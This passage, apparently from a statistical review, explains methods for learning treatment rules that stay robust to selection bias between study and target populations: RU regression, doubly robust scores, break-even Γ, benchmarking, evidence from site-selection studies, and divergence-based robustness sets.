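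Even networks of this size can memorise a small trial. With enough covariates, every participant has a unique record, and a flexible a can match each participant's own loss. Then (loss − a)₊ is zero for everyone, and the RU loss reduces to

loss/Γ + (1 − 1/Γ)loss = loss.

Γ no longer affects the estimate, so the estimated worst case is no worse than the average. The rule is therefore no longer protected against differences between the study and target populations. The network for the rule can also overfit by assigning each participant whichever treatment happened to go with a good result.

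Both teams use early stopping to guard against overfitting. They hold out some of the study participants, compute the average RU loss on them after each pass through the training data, and keep the version of the networks with the lowest loss. In the treatment experiments, training runs for at most 50 passes. The held-out loss has to be the RU loss at the Γ used in training, because an ordinary loss would favour a less robust rule. Because the held-out participants also come from the study population, early stopping cannot show whether Γ is large enough.

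If the rule must be linear or ignore some covariate, the analyst multiplies each participant's RU loss by the covariate weight. Sahoo and colleagues prove that minimizing the weighted average loss with respect to a gives the rule's worst-case mean loss in the target population. The analyst must also apply these weights when computing the held-out loss.

The rule should be simple, but a should be flexible, because the cut-offs can vary with the covariates in complicated ways even under a linear rule. If a is also linear, the estimate overstates the worst-case loss. The overstatement may be larger for some rules than for others, which could lead the analyst to pick the wrong one. Sahoo and colleagues therefore use a one-layer network for a linear rule and a full network for a.

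### A value function that is not concave

The loss above uses a value that is linear in p. In the 2023 version of their paper, Lei and colleagues use a curved one for max-min:

log(1 + exp(2p − 1)) Y(1) + log(1 + exp(1 − 2p)) Y(0).

They call their value functions for max-min and the gain criterion smooth and concave, and conclude that both learning problems are convex, which would mean training can't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't the best solution. The concavity claim fails for recovery scores, earnings, voting and most other outcomes that analysts code as positive numbers, because the value functions use log(1 + exp(u)), which is convex in u. Its slope increases from 0 to 1 as u grows, and multiplying it by a positive outcome keeps it convex.

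Gradient ascent can settle on the wrong rule, as it can for the clinic's younger patients. Their mean scores in the trial are 0.50 with the drug and 0.40 without it, and we take Γ = 1 for simplicity. The function equals 0.68 at p = 0, 0.62 at p = 0.5 and 0.78 at p = 1. Its maximum is correctly at full treatment, but it has a minimum at p = 0.39. Gradient ascent that starts below 0.39 therefore ends at p = 0 and withholds a drug that should be given.

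The same mistake appears in one of their proofs, for the case where the two options are equally good. The proof places the maximum at one half, but when the outcome is positive, that point is the minimum. This doesn't affect the decision, since either treatment is optimal in that case. The theorem that the highest point gives the correct max-min decision still holds, but training is not guaranteed to find that point. In their simulations, the learned rules came close to the correct ones anyway, and no network is convex in its own parameters, whichever value function it uses.

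For max-min, subtracting the highest possible outcome from every outcome leaves none positive, which makes the value function concave. Both lower bounds fall by the same amount, so the decision stays the same. This doesn't work for the gain criterion, whose value function contains the difference between treated and untreated outcomes. The two arms enter with opposite signs, so making one arm's contribution concave makes the other's convex.

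The linear value needs no repair. Whatever the sign of an outcome, the loss is linear in p. The first two terms of the RU loss are then linear in p and a, and the third is the positive part of a linear expression, which is convex. For a gain over a baseline π₀, the value is (p(x) − π₀(x))s, where

s = WY/e − (1 − W)Y/(1 − e)

is the participant's contribution to the estimated effect. This is linear in p too, so both problems are convex in p and a. Lei and colleagues use linear values themselves when they prove their formulas for the optimal rules.

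Rounding p to 0 or 1 at one half does not make an unrestricted rule worse, because neither criterion improves from splitting a group between treatments. A restricted rule may perform best with probabilities between 0 and 1, and rounding those can make it worse. A tree-shaped rule can't be trained this way because its splits do not change smoothly.

### Why minimax regret is harder

A single RU loss of this kind does not work for minimax regret with deterministic rules. Lei and colleagues show that a rule restricted to p = 0 or p = 1 minimises worst-case regret if it maximises the worst case of (2p − 1)(Y(1) − Y(0)). But training requires p to take values between 0 and 1. In the trial at Γ = 1.2, the effect lies between −0.043 and 0.206, so the worst case is −0.043 at p = 1, −0.206 at p = 0, and exactly 0 at p = 0.5. The solution to the relaxed problem is therefore p = 0.5 in every group where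 the sign of the effect is uncertain, which are the groups where the analyst needs an answer.

To prevent this, they add the term log|2p − 1|, which falls to minus infinity as p approaches one half. This gives the function two peaks, and training that starts on the wrong side of one half cannot cross to the other. They leave an algorithm for this criterion to future work.

Unrestricted rules allow a way round that their paper does not consider. Use two losses, −ps for the harm from treating and (1 − p)s for the benefit lost by withholding, and give each its own auxiliary function. Each RU loss is convex. After minimising over the auxiliary functions, their sum in a covariate group is

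−pL + (1 − p)U = U − p(L + U),

where L and U are again the lowest and highest possible effects. This is smallest at p = 1 when L + U is positive and at p = 0 when it is negative, which is the deterministic minimax regret rule. In the trial, the sum is 0.043 for treating and 0.206 for withholding. Nobody has tested how well this works with real samples, and the plug-in rule that compares interval midpoints is simpler when the bounds are easy to estimate.

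The same trick fails for restricted rules. In a group where treatment certainly helps, treating has zero regret but enters the sum as −L, which is negative. Under a restricted rule, that negative term could offset real regret in another group.

### What the theory of RU regression covers

The June 2026 draft of *Learning from a Biased Sample* contains the strongest results on RU regression. Sahoo and colleagues study predicting a numerical outcome with a loss, such as squared error, that depends only on the prediction error and curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola. They also assume that outcomes lie in a bounded range and have a positive density there.

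Under these conditions, only one pair of functions minimises the average RU loss in an unlimited sample: the best robust prediction and the cut-off for the worst losses at each x. The RU loss is not strongly convex. It has flat or straight stretches, which could make the minimum hard to locate. However, Sahoo and colleagues show that its average is strongly convex close to the minimum, so a small excess in average RU loss there means that the estimated functions are near the right ones.

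They use this to bound the estimation error. If the functions have about k derivatives and there are d covariates, the error shrinks at the rate

(log n / n)^(k/(2k + d)),

where n is the sample size. The best possible rate for ordinary nonparametric regression is the same without the logarithm. Allowing for biased selection therefore costs almost nothing in rate, though both problems need a lot of data when there are many covariates. With k = 2 and the logarithm set aside, halving the error takes about six times as many participants with one covariate and 128 times as many with ten. The same rate holds in the target population as long as no kind of person is vastly more common there than in the study.

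The theorem applies to estimates built from polynomials or splines, but not to the neural networks that the paper uses in practice or to the Poisson loss in its health-survey study, which depends on more than the prediction error.

The results on the unique minimiser, local strong convexity and the rate cover only prediction. Their assumptions fail for a treatment rule because its value is linear in p. If L₁ and L₀ are equal in some group, every p is optimal there, so the minimiser is not unique. If they differ, the best p is 0 or 1, where the objective has no curvature. The density assumption also fails at those points, because a rule that treats nobody in a group gives all of that group's treated participants the same value, zero.

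Lei and colleagues prove that, for continuous outcomes, minimising the RU loss is also equivalent to optimising the worst case when learning treatment rules. Their result concerns the exact average over the study population, and they give no limit on how far a rule learned from 2,000 participants can fall short of the best one.

### Scores that tolerate estimation error

Such limits exist for related problems. The method behind them gives each participant a score, and the average score equals a rule's worst-case value. Small errors in the estimates used to compute the scores hardly change this average.

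The first ingredient is a transformed outcome. For the lower bound on one arm, with cut-off q, it is

y/Γ + (1 − 1/Γ)q − (Γ − 1/Γ)(q − y)₊.

This is the RU loss with its sign reversed, written for outcomes instead of losses. Among the clinic's treated younger participants, 60 percent score 0.70 and 40 percent score 0.20. At Γ = 2 the cut-off is 0.20, and the formula turns 0.70 into 0.45 and leaves 0.20 unchanged. The lower bound is the average, 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.35. If the analyst sets the cut-off at 0.30 instead, the average falls to 0.34. As with RU regression, a wrong cut-off weakens the guarantee but does not invalidate it.

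The second ingredient is g(x), a regression prediction of the transformed outcome. The score for the treated arm is

g(x) + (W/e)(transformed outcome − g(x)).

Suppose the regression predicts 0.33 when the correct value is 0.35, and the trial treated half its participants. The score is 0.33 for every untreated participant, 0.57 for a treated participant who recovered well and 0.07 for one who did not. The scores still average 0.35, the correct value. Because the trial fixes the treatment probability, a poor regression adds noise but no bias.

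The analyst computes the same score for the untreated arm and subtracts it from the treated arm's score. The best rule maximizes the sum of these differences over the people it treats. Any software that can search for a good tree or linear rule can do this step. A restricted rule also needs covariate weights.

The analyst should compute each participant's score using cut-offs and regressions fitted on other participants. Cross-fitting does this by splitting the sample into, say, ten parts and fitting the cut-offs and regressions for each part on the other nine. A participant's outcome then cannot determine the cut-off applied to it, which prevents the memorisation problem that early stopping addresses in RU regression.

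### Results for confounded data and for compliers

Jin and colleagues construct such scores for data in which unmeasured factors influenced who got the treatment. They start from the sharp bounds that Dorn, Guo and Kallus (2025) developed under Tan's model. Because the treatment probabilities are unknown, the scores also correct for errors in estimating them. Small errors in the estimated inputs affect the average score only through their products and squares. Two errors of 0.1, for example, produce a combined error of about 0.01, which is comparable to sampling error with 10,000 observations. The analyst can therefore estimate the inputs with random forests and other flexible methods, which may converge slowly, as long as the errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4).

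Their main theorem bounds how far the estimated rule's worst-case value is expected to fall short of that of the best rule in the chosen class. The bound is of order √(v/n), where n is the sample size and v is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how many different ways a class of rules can divide people up. For linear rules with d features, v is d + 1. Quadrupling the sample size halves the bound. The theorem covers worst-case welfare and worst-case improvement over no treatment, both of which are linear in the treatment probability. It does not cover minimax regret across target populations.

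*Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* applies the same idea to compliers. Principal ignorability assumes that, given the covariates, compliers respond on average like the other people in their observed group. The paper bounds how far the outcome distributions may differ. Its limits on the density ratio depend on the share of compliers, which the analyst must also estimate, so the scores need an additional term. In a numerical example, an error of 0.04 in one estimated probability produces a bias of 0.019 without this term and 0.0019 with it. The estimates converge to valid bounds if the estimated probabilities of taking the treatment are correct and either the assignment probabilities or the outcome regressions are correct. A wrong quantile model widens the bounds, but they remain valid.

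For trees of fixed depth, the paper also shows that the learned rule's worst-case value approaches that of the best tree. It derives a confidence interval for that value, which requires one tree to be clearly better than all substantially different ones.

### What carries over to biased selection

Much of the algebra carries over. If the limits on the density ratio are fixed at 1/Γ and Γ, the transformed outcome in the complier paper becomes the one given above. The analyst chooses Γ, so the scores need no correction for estimating the limits. A randomised trial supplies the treatment probabilities, which removes one of the hardest parts of the confounded problem. A single target population can contain the worst cases for both arms, so combining scores from the two arms does not make the guarantee needlessly weak.

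None of these papers proves a √(v/n) limit for treatment rules under Γ-biased sampling, and their theorems do not carry over automatically. When the target has the same covariate distribution as the study, a proof would probably resemble the one by Jin and colleagues. A proof would be harder for a restricted rule when the covariate distributions differ, because the analyst must also estimate the covariate weights. The complier example shows how a score can go wrong if it omits an estimated quantity that the objective depends on. Both papers assume a smooth distribution of outcomes near the cut-off, which rules out yes-or-no outcomes.

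| | Plug-in | RU regression | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the analyst fits | Means, cut-offs and tail means, separately | The rule and a(x, w), together | Cut-offs and regressions, then the rule |
| Criteria | All three for unrestricted rules | Max-min and gain; minimax regret needs two losses and an unrestricted rule | Max-min and gain |
| Restricted rules | Needs a further search | Linear and other smooth rules, with covariate weights | Trees and linear rules, with covariate weights |
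| Effect of a wrong cut-off | Bound may be too high or too low | Guarantee too weak, unless a has overfitted | Guarantee too weak |
| Main danger | Few observations in the tails | Memorising the sample | Noisy scores when few people got one of the treatments |
| To try another Γ | Refit cut-offs and tail means | Retrain both networks | Refit cut-offs and regressions, search again |
| Proved limit on the shortfall of a treatment rule | None for biased selection | None; rates for prediction only | For confounded data, not for biased selection |

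For yes-or-no outcomes and an unrestricted rule, plug-in estimation is the natural choice because it needs only two regressions. Scores work better if the rule has to be a short tree that staff can read. RU regression suits continuous outcomes with many covariates, preferably with the linear value. An analyst with enough data can also run two methods and look at the people on whom they disagree. If the estimated bounds for those people are close together, the choice of method hardly matters, but if they are far apart, at least one of the fits has a problem that the analyst should find before anyone uses the rule.

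## Deciding how much selection bias to allow

The depression trial's data fit both the clinic, where Γ has to be 2, and its neighbour, where Γ = 1 is enough, and enrolling more participants would not help to choose between the two values. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (Kido, 2022) uses a different measure of how far two populations can differ, but there too the allowed distance stays at a fixed positive value however large the sample, whereas a margin for sampling error would shrink to zero. Cross-validation within the study doesn't help either. It tends to favour Γ = 1, because the naive rule does best on average among the study's own participants.

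The analyst therefore has to bring in outside information about selection, or report how the decision depends on Γ.

### The break-even Γ

An analyst who cannot defend any particular Γ can still report the smallest one at which the decision changes. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) uses the term "robustness value" for a similar quantity, the minimum strength that an omitted variable would need to overturn a conclusion. The procedure is short:

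1. Choose the criterion and find the decision at Γ = 1.
2. Raise Γ in small steps and recompute the bounds for each covariate group.
3. Record the Γ at which each group's decision changes.
4. For a rule as a whole, average the guaranteed gain over the target's covariates and record the Γ at which it reaches zero.

The first three steps need only the study data, while the fourth also needs the target's covariates.

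In the trial with success rates of 38 and 30 percent, the break-even Γ for a guaranteed gain was 1.13, ignoring age. The table adds the version in which treatment helps people under 50 and harms older people, with half of the target population assumed to be under 50, as in the trial.

| Decision | Compared with | Certain to be better up to Γ of |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone, ignoring age | Treating no one | 1.13 |
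| Treat everyone, with Γ applied within each age group | Treating no one | 1.18 |
| Treat people under 50 | Not treating them | 1.29 |
| Withhold treatment from people aged 50 and over | Treating them | 1.29 |

The population-wide figures make the evidence look weaker than it is in either age group, because they combine a benefit in one group with a harm in the other. Population-wide figures can also make the evidence look stronger than it is for a group whose decision would change at 1.02.

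Treatment lowers the younger group's failure rate from 50 to 30 percent, a benefit of 20 percentage points, and the older group's success rate from 10 to 6 percent, a harm of 4 points. Both groups have the same break-even Γ because it depends on the ratio of the rates. Each rate falls by a factor of 5/3, and the break-even Γ is the square root of that factor.

With many covariate groups, the analyst can plot the share of the target population that the rule treats at each Γ. In the voting experiment by Lei and colleagues, the naive rule treated 66 percent of the target population. The rule that required a guaranteed gain over no treatment treated 44 percent at Γ = 1.1, 15 percent at 1.3 and nobody at 1.5. So for roughly a fifth of the population, the naive rule would send the letter even though a gain is no longer guaranteed at Γ = 1.1.

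The break-even value is an estimate. If the trial had 500 people in each arm, a 95 percent confidence interval around 1.13 would run from about 1.03 to 1.23. The break-even value also depends on the criterion. With yes-or-no outcomes, max-min and minimax regret without randomising follow the naive rule at every Γ, so they have no break-even value. Reporting "no change at any Γ" for them would give a false impression of strong evidence.

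The main weakness of a break-even value is that it doesn't indicate whether selection that strong is plausible. A reader who knows nothing about how the trial recruited its participants can't judge whether 1.29 is reassuring. A Γ above the break-even value means only that at least one permitted target population would reverse the decision, not that the decision is wrong.

### Benchmarking against a measured covariate

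Benchmarking gives that number something to stand next to. The analyst pretends that one measured covariate was never recorded and calculates the Γ that its absence would have required. This takes records of the covariate from both populations:

1. Hide one covariate, Z, and group people by the remaining ones.
2. Within each group, divide the study share of each value of Z by its target share. By Bayes' rule, the result is the selection rate of people with that value relative to the group's average.
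3. Take the largest of these ratios and their inverses. This is the benchmark for Z.
4. Repeat for the other covariates, and ask someone who knows how recruitment worked whether an unmeasured trait could have mattered more.

Among the clinic's younger patients, everyone scores 0.40 without the drug. With it, 60 percent of the younger study participants scored 0.70 and 40 percent scored 0.20. The drug loses its advantage if the share of low scores rises from 40 to 60 percent, so the break-even Γ is 60/40 = 1.5. If half of the younger participants had a job, compared with 40 percent of the clinic's younger patients, then employed people joined the study at 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 times the average rate and the others at 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 times. The inverse of 0.83 is 1.2, so the benchmark is 1.25, the larger of the two factors.

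The drug is not a safe choice at this clinic, even though an unmeasured trait would have to affect selection considerably more than employment did to make it a bad one. Help at home had such an effect, since patients who had it joined at twice the average rate. An analyst who used 1.25 as an upper limit would report a lowest possible mean of 0.45 on the drug and prescribe it, but the younger patients would average 0.35.

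The literature warns against this use of benchmarks. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) stresses that benchmarks do not bound the actual omitted variable unless the analyst makes the strong assumption that it resembles the observed ones. *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025), which applies benchmarking to Tan's model among others, cautions that benchmarking cannot rule out omitted confounders and finds it most useful when researchers already have good reason to know what kinds of covariates drive the process. Trials tend to record the covariates that are easy to record, and these are not a random selection of the covariates that matter.

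Several unmeasured traits can also act together. Two independent traits that each raised selection by a factor of 1.25 would raise it by a factor of 1.56 for people with both, which is above the break-even factor of 1.5.

Rare categories create a different problem because the benchmark is a maximum, so a few people can determine it. If night-shift workers made up 2 percent of the clinic's patients and 0.5 percent of participants, the benchmark would be 4, and in a trial of 400 people it would be based on two participants. The analyst should report how many people each ratio is based on. *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results* (2022) takes a less extreme approach, comparing the weights estimated with and without a covariate. The researcher then specifies how strong an omitted variable is relative to that covariate, where 1 means equal strength.

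### When a trait is badly unbalanced but outcomes are not

The employment benchmark describes selection on a trait, but Γ only has to cover selection on outcomes. These can be far apart. Let u be the value of an unmeasured trait, and suppose that people with the same covariates and the same u have the same outcome distribution in both populations. Within a covariate group,

q(y)/p(y) = Σ [q(u)/p(u)] × p(u | y),

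where the sum runs over the values of u, and p(u | y) is the share of study participants with outcome y who have trait value u. The density ratio for an outcome is thus an average of the ratios for the trait. It can never be more extreme than they are, and it comes close to them only if the outcome nearly reveals the trait.

In their voting experiment, Lei and colleagues chose a study population in which 67 percent had voted in the 2004 primary, against 18 percent of the target population, and left this information out of the learning procedure. Past voters are therefore 0.27 times as common in the target as in the study, so Γ would have to be 3.7 to cover selection by past voting. But suppose, for illustration, that 40 percent of past voters and 25 percent of the others vote when they get no letter. Turnout without a letter is then 35.1 percent in the study and 27.7 percent in the target,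 and a Γ of 1.27 covers the difference. The analyst repeats the calculation for turnout with a letter and uses the larger Γ.

The same distinction changes the employment benchmark. Suppose 70 percent of employed participants and 50 percent of the others scored well on the drug. Moving from the study's employment rate to the clinic's lowers the share who do well from 60 to 58 percent and raises the share who do badly from 40 to 42 percent, so the outcome benchmark is only 1.05. For help at home, the selection and outcome benchmarks are equal because in this example it fully determines the score. An analyst usually can't know whether an unrecorded trait fully determines the score, so the selection benchmark is safer.

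*Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* states a similar idea for average effects. Under a linear model, the bias equals how much a trait changes the effect, multiplied by the trait's imbalance between the two populations. Help at home raises the drug's effect by 0.50, from −0.20 to +0.30, and the share of patients with help at home differs by 0.30 between the trial and the clinic. The product, 0.15, is the gap between the trial's effect of +0.10 and the clinic's −0.05. Clinicians may find the change in effect and the imbalance easier to discuss than a ratio of selection probabilities.

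### Outcomes from other sites or from the target

If the study ran at several sites, the analyst can treat each in turn as the target:

1. Leave out one site and compute bounds from the others, weighted to its covariates.
2. Find the smallest Γ at which the bounds contain the left-out site's mean outcome in each arm.
3. Repeat for every site, and choose a Γ that would have covered most of them.

Unlike benchmarking, this method uses observed differences in outcomes. It needs individual records from all sites. It also needs many people at each site, because chance differences look like selection bias. Two sites with a true success rate of 38 percent and 100 treated people each will typically differ by about seven percentage points. That difference alone would suggest a Γ of about 1.2 when the correct value is 1.

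The resulting Γ is also a minimum. A mean can stay within the bounds even when individual outcomes shift by more than the limit allows, and a new site may differ from the old sites in ways that the old sites did not differ from each other.

A small sample from the target population avoids this last problem, provided it includes treated people. Many organisations can easily collect outcomes under current practice, but these are often outcomes without the treatment. At the clinic, such a sample would be misleading because its outcomes would exactly match the trial's untreated outcomes, suggesting that Γ = 1.

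Suppose the clinic instead gave the drug to 50 of its younger patients and 15 did well. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share who do well would run from about 17 to 43 percent, compared with 60 percent in the trial, which puts Γ between about 1.4 and 3.5. This range is wide, but it excludes the employment benchmark of 1.25. With a few hundred such patients, the clinic could estimate the drug's effect directly and would have little need for Γ.

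### How large selection bias has been in practice

Real selection bias is rarely measured, because doing so requires knowing the effect of the same treatment both in the places that studied it and in the places that did not. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) uses data from 111 randomised trials of letters that the company Opower mails to households, with energy-saving tips and a comparison of their energy use with that of their neighbours. The trials covered 8.6 million American households. The paper uses individual records from the first ten sites, with 508,000 households, to predict the average effect at the next 101.

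The average saving was about 1.7 percent of electricity use at the early sites, while the true average at the later sites was 1.26 percent. Weighting the early households to match the later sites' covariates gave a prediction 0.41 percentage points too high, which closed almost none of the gap. A linear adjustment widened it, with a prediction 0.66 points too high. Electric heating was more common at the later sites (36 percent of households against 12 percent) and was associated with larger savings in the early data. This raised the prediction by 0.24 points, even though the later sites' true saving was lower. In a national programme, the errors would overstate first-year savings by $560 million to $920 million.

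Allcott traces the bias to several kinds of selection. Utilities with richer and more environmentally minded customers adopted the programme earlier, and those customers responded more. Many utilities also started with heavy users and expanded to other households later. But the site characteristics he could measure explained just under a third of the decline in savings from earlier to later sites, and across the 101 later sites, predicted and actual effects were uncorrelated. This counts against benchmarking, which assumes that measured differences are some guide to unmeasured ones.

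Even a Γ close to 1 can allow errors of a third to a half of the true effect. Suppose electricity use among comparable households is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 20 percent of average use. An error of 0.66 percentage points is then 0.033 standard deviations, which a Γ of 1.02 would allow. The early sites' estimated saving would have a break-even Γ of about 1.05. A Γ of 1.2 would let mean use in each arm move by almost 3 percent in either direction, which is more than the whole effect. No value of Γ is small for every outcome, so an analyst should be wary of borrowing one from a study of a different outcome.

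The bias can also run the other way. *Estimates of External Bias in Impact Evaluations that Select Sites Purposively* (Bell, Orr and colleagues, 2012) compares the estimated impact of the Reading First programme across all school districts in 15 states with its estimated impact in only those districts that had taken part in some other, unrelated evaluation. The difference estimates the bias that would have resulted from studying Reading First in those districts alone. *Estimates of External Validity Bias When Impact Evaluations Select Sites Nonrandomly* (Bell, Olsen and colleagues, 2016) uses district lists from 11 such evaluations and finds that the estimated impact would be 0.10 standard deviations too low on average.

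If test scores are normally distributed, a bias of 0.10 requires a Γ of at least 1.06 when the two arms shift in opposite directions and at least 1.13 when only one arm shifts. These are minimums because they assume that selection shifts the mean as far as Γ allows. But 0.10 is the total bias from the choice of districts, and covariate weights might remove some of it.

*Cluster Sampling Bias in Government-Sponsored Evaluations*, a review of employment and welfare pilots in England, did not find such bias. In the pilots it covered, officials were no more likely to choose districts with characteristics that would increase the effect. Only about four in ten studies reported the variables used to choose sites, so readers of the rest had little basis for judging which values of Γ were plausible.

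In newer work, Boyarsky and colleagues try to separate differences in who lives at a site, which covariate weights can address, from differences in local conditions that change the treatment effect. In their microcredit data, the same assumption about local conditions narrows the range of possible effects considerably for one country but leaves it wide for another. A Γ taken from one pair of sites may therefore be a poor guide for another pair.

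Researchers can also reduce the Γ they will need by using random or balanced selection to choose sites. A project summary from IES, the research arm of the US Department of Education, reports that both methods produced less bias than hand-picking sites, even when a large share of sites declined to take part. Allcott found that a modest number of randomly chosen Opower sites predicted the overall average better than a larger number taken in the order they joined.

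### Fixing Γ before fitting the rule

Γ is easy to misuse because the decision can depend heavily on it. An agency that wanted to send the voting letters could use a gain rule with Γ = 1.1 and mail 44 percent of the population. If it wanted to save postage, it could use Γ = 1.5 and mail nobody. It could justify either choice afterwards, so the analyst should write down a range for Γ, and the reasons for it, before fitting any rule, and then publish the decisions across the whole range. Break-even values don't prevent this misuse, because someone who already knows that the decision changes at 1.29 may find 1.25 more plausible if it gives the decision they prefer.

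A single Γ is also hard to defend if the study recruited different groups in different ways. Suppose that in the yes-or-no trial the younger participants answered an advertisement, while doctors enrolled nearly every eligible older patient. A limit of 1.5 may be reasonable for the younger group and 1.1 for the older group. Both groups have a break-even of 1.29, so we can then conclude from the trial that treatment harms the older group on average, but we can't determine the sign of the younger group's effect. With a common Γ of 1.2 we could determine both signs, but with 1.3 we could determine neither. Letting Γ vary between groups adds little work, and RU regression can use a function Γ(x).

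## Other ways to describe how the target may differ

A limit of Γ within each covariate group suits a study that selected people partly on unrecorded traits. Other situations call for a different robustness set. An agency may not know the ages and incomes of the people it will serve, or may expect outcomes that no participant had. A lender may be entering a country where interest rates are unlike those in any earlier trial. The choice of robustness set can change the rule as well as the guarantee.

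### Limiting covariates and outcomes together

The nearest alternative compares each person's chance of selection with the average for the whole target population, not with the average for people who have the same covariates:

1/Γ ≤ Pr[S = 1 | X = x, Y = y] / Pr[S = 1] ≤ Γ.

Sahoo and colleagues call this unconditional Γ-biased sampling. It allows every reweighting of the study population by factors between 1/Γ and Γ, so a difference in covariates now counts toward the limit. The worst case gives weight Γ to the worst 1/(Γ + 1) share of the whole study, and some groups may contain none of those people.

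In their two-group prediction example, group A makes up three quarters of the study and has outcomes of 10 or −10, while group B has outcomes of 4 or −4. The ordinary predictions are 3.33 for group A and 1.33 for group B. Biased selection may have inflated the share of positive outcomes in either group, so a cautious analyst would move both predictions towards zero.

Under the conditional limit with Γ = 1.25, negative outcomes could make up 41.7 percent of either group instead of 33.3 percent, which would halve the predictions to 1.67 for A and 0.67 for B. Under the joint limit, the extra weight falls on the 44.4 percent of people with the largest prediction errors. These people are all in A, because the prediction for A is off by 13.3 for negative outcomes and 6.7 for positive ones, while the prediction for B is never off by more than 5.3. A's prediction therefore drops to 2.19. Group B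 becomes rarer, but its mix of outcomes doesn't change, so its prediction stays at 1.33 for every Γ. When Γ is above about 1.43, A's prediction is lower than B's.

Part of the pessimism is also unnecessary. The worst case raises A's share of the population from 75 to 80 percent, but the predictor already has each person's group as an input and can treat the groups separately.

The waste is larger at the depression clinic. Younger patients with help at home make up 48 percent of the trial but only 12 percent of the clinic, so the joint limit includes the clinic only if Γ is at least 4. With a Γ of 4, the naive rule's guaranteed mean score is 0.27. With known ages and a conditional Γ of 2, it is 0.38, which is also the actual mean.

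The joint limit is still useful when a rule must be simple and nobody knows the target's covariates, because a conditional limit would need covariate weights that are unavailable. It is also easier to estimate, because it requires predicting one cut-off number instead of a function of the covariates. It suits a decision-maker who wants to protect the people with the lowest outcomes, whatever group they belong to. Adjaho and Christensen (2022), in *Externally Valid Policy Choice*, note that Qi, Pang and Liu (2023) limit the density ratio in this way for treatment rules.

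### Divergence balls

A different approach limits the overall distance between the two populations. The most common measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the target population's average of the logarithm of the density ratio:

KL(Q, P) = E_Q[log(q/p)] ≤ ρ.

The set of all targets within the radius ρ is called a ball. For a mean outcome, the lowest value in the ball is

max over λ > 0 of { −λ log E_P[exp(−Y/λ)] − λρ },

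and the analyst can search for the rule and λ together. The worst case gives an outcome y a weight proportional to exp(−y/λ). The weights change smoothly, without the sudden jump at a cut-off that Γ produces.

Because the ball limits only an average, individual ratios can be extreme. In the trial with a 38 percent success rate under treatment, Γ = 1.2 and a KL ball with ρ = 0.0087 both allow the rate to fall to 31.7 percent. But if a side effect affected 1 in 1,000 participants, it could affect up to about 7.5 in 1,000 people in the target under that ball, compared with 1.2 in 1,000 under Γ = 1.2. The ball also includes uniform shifts, which no finite Γ allows. For a normally distributed outcome, the worst case shifts the whole distribution down by √(2ρ) standard deviations.

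Si and co-authors (2020) put a KL ball around the joint distribution of covariates and potential outcomes. Mandal reports that Kallus, Mao, Wang and Zhou (2022) added doubly robust estimation, and that the shortfall of their learned rule shrinks in proportion to 1/√n even when the treatment probabilities must be estimated flexibly. Wang and co-authors (2025) let only the outcomes given covariates change. They obtained the same rate and proved that no method can beat it in general.

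Mandal instead keeps the conditional effects fixed and lets only the covariates vary, maximising

min over Q in the ball of E_Q[(2π(X) − 1) τ(X)].

The algorithm splits the data into three parts. It uses two of them to estimate the outcome regressions and treatment probabilities, then uses these estimates to compute a doubly robust score for each person in the third. It then searches for the rule with the best worst-case average score. It works with KL balls and with sets based on the chi-squared divergence and on CVaR. A related version lets the shares of known subgroups vary while the effects within them stay the same.

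This kind of robustness matters only for restricted rules, since the best unrestricted rule does not depend on the mix of covariates. That limits the paper's most striking theorem, which shows that the shortfall can shrink faster than 1/√n and almost as fast as 1/n. The theorem requires few people to have effects near zero and the permitted rules to include the naive rule. The naive rule is then already the max-min rule, so the fast rate applies where robustness does not change the best decision. The paper's simulated welfare-to-work data also fall outside the set, because treatment helps better-educated people in the training counties and harms them in the test counties, and no reweighting of covariates can produce that reversal.

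The radius is hard to choose. Hatt, Tschernutter and Feuerriegel (2021), in *Generalizing Off-Policy Learning under Sample Selection Bias*, argue that experts such as clinicians struggle to express the distance between populations as a divergence. Mandal suggests using a small sample from the target or differences between study sites, but leaves the method to future work.

### Separate budgets for covariates and outcomes

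The KL divergence between two populations is the distance between their covariate distributions plus the average distance between their outcome distributions given covariates. At the clinic, the difference in age contributes 0.382 and the difference in help at home contributes 0.074, for a total of 0.455 (the parts are rounded). Age, which the analyst can measure, accounts for more than four fifths of the distance.

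A joint ball with ρ = 0.455 is just large enough to include the clinic, but its worst case can use the whole radius to shift outcomes, which lowers the naive rule's guaranteed mean score to about 0.28. In that worst case, three quarters of the target population are younger patients without help at home, although the analyst may know that only 40 percent of the clinic's patients are under 50.

A factored set puts separate limits on how far the covariates and the outcomes may differ from the study's. If the patients' ages are known, the analyst can fix them and allow a KL distance of 0.184 within each age group, which is how far the younger patients' support differs from the trial's. The guarantee then rises to 0.38. If the ages are unknown, the worst case is a clinic with only younger patients, and the guarantee is still 0.35.

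Mu and co-authors also separate covariate shift from outcome shift. Kido uses one distance to limit how far outcomes can shift within each covariate group and, if the target's covariate distribution is unknown, a divergence to limit how far that distribution can shift. The analyst first computes the worst mean outcome for each group and treatment, then finds the worst mix of groups. Adjaho and Christensen point out that existing methods for covariate shift can handle the second step. Separate limits make sense when the analyst knows more about one kind of shift than the other, but they require two radii instead of one.

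### When robustness only subtracts a constant

KL divergence ignores how far apart two values are. Adjaho and Christensen illustrate this with a cash-transfer programme for families whose children live 1, 2 or 10 miles from school. In the study, 80 percent live 2 miles away and the rest are split equally between the other two distances. One target has 80 percent at 1 mile and another has 80 percent at 10 miles, with the rest again split equally. Both targets have a KL divergence of 1.456 from the study. If the study had included nobody at 10 miles, the divergence would be infinite for both.

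The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average change in people's values that turns one population into the other. In this example the change is measured in miles, so the distances are 0.70 and 5.60. For treatment rules, Adjaho and Christensen measure the change to one person as the sum of the changes in Y(0), Y(1) and the covariates, and allow an average change of up to ε. A target population can then contain outcomes that never occurred in the study.

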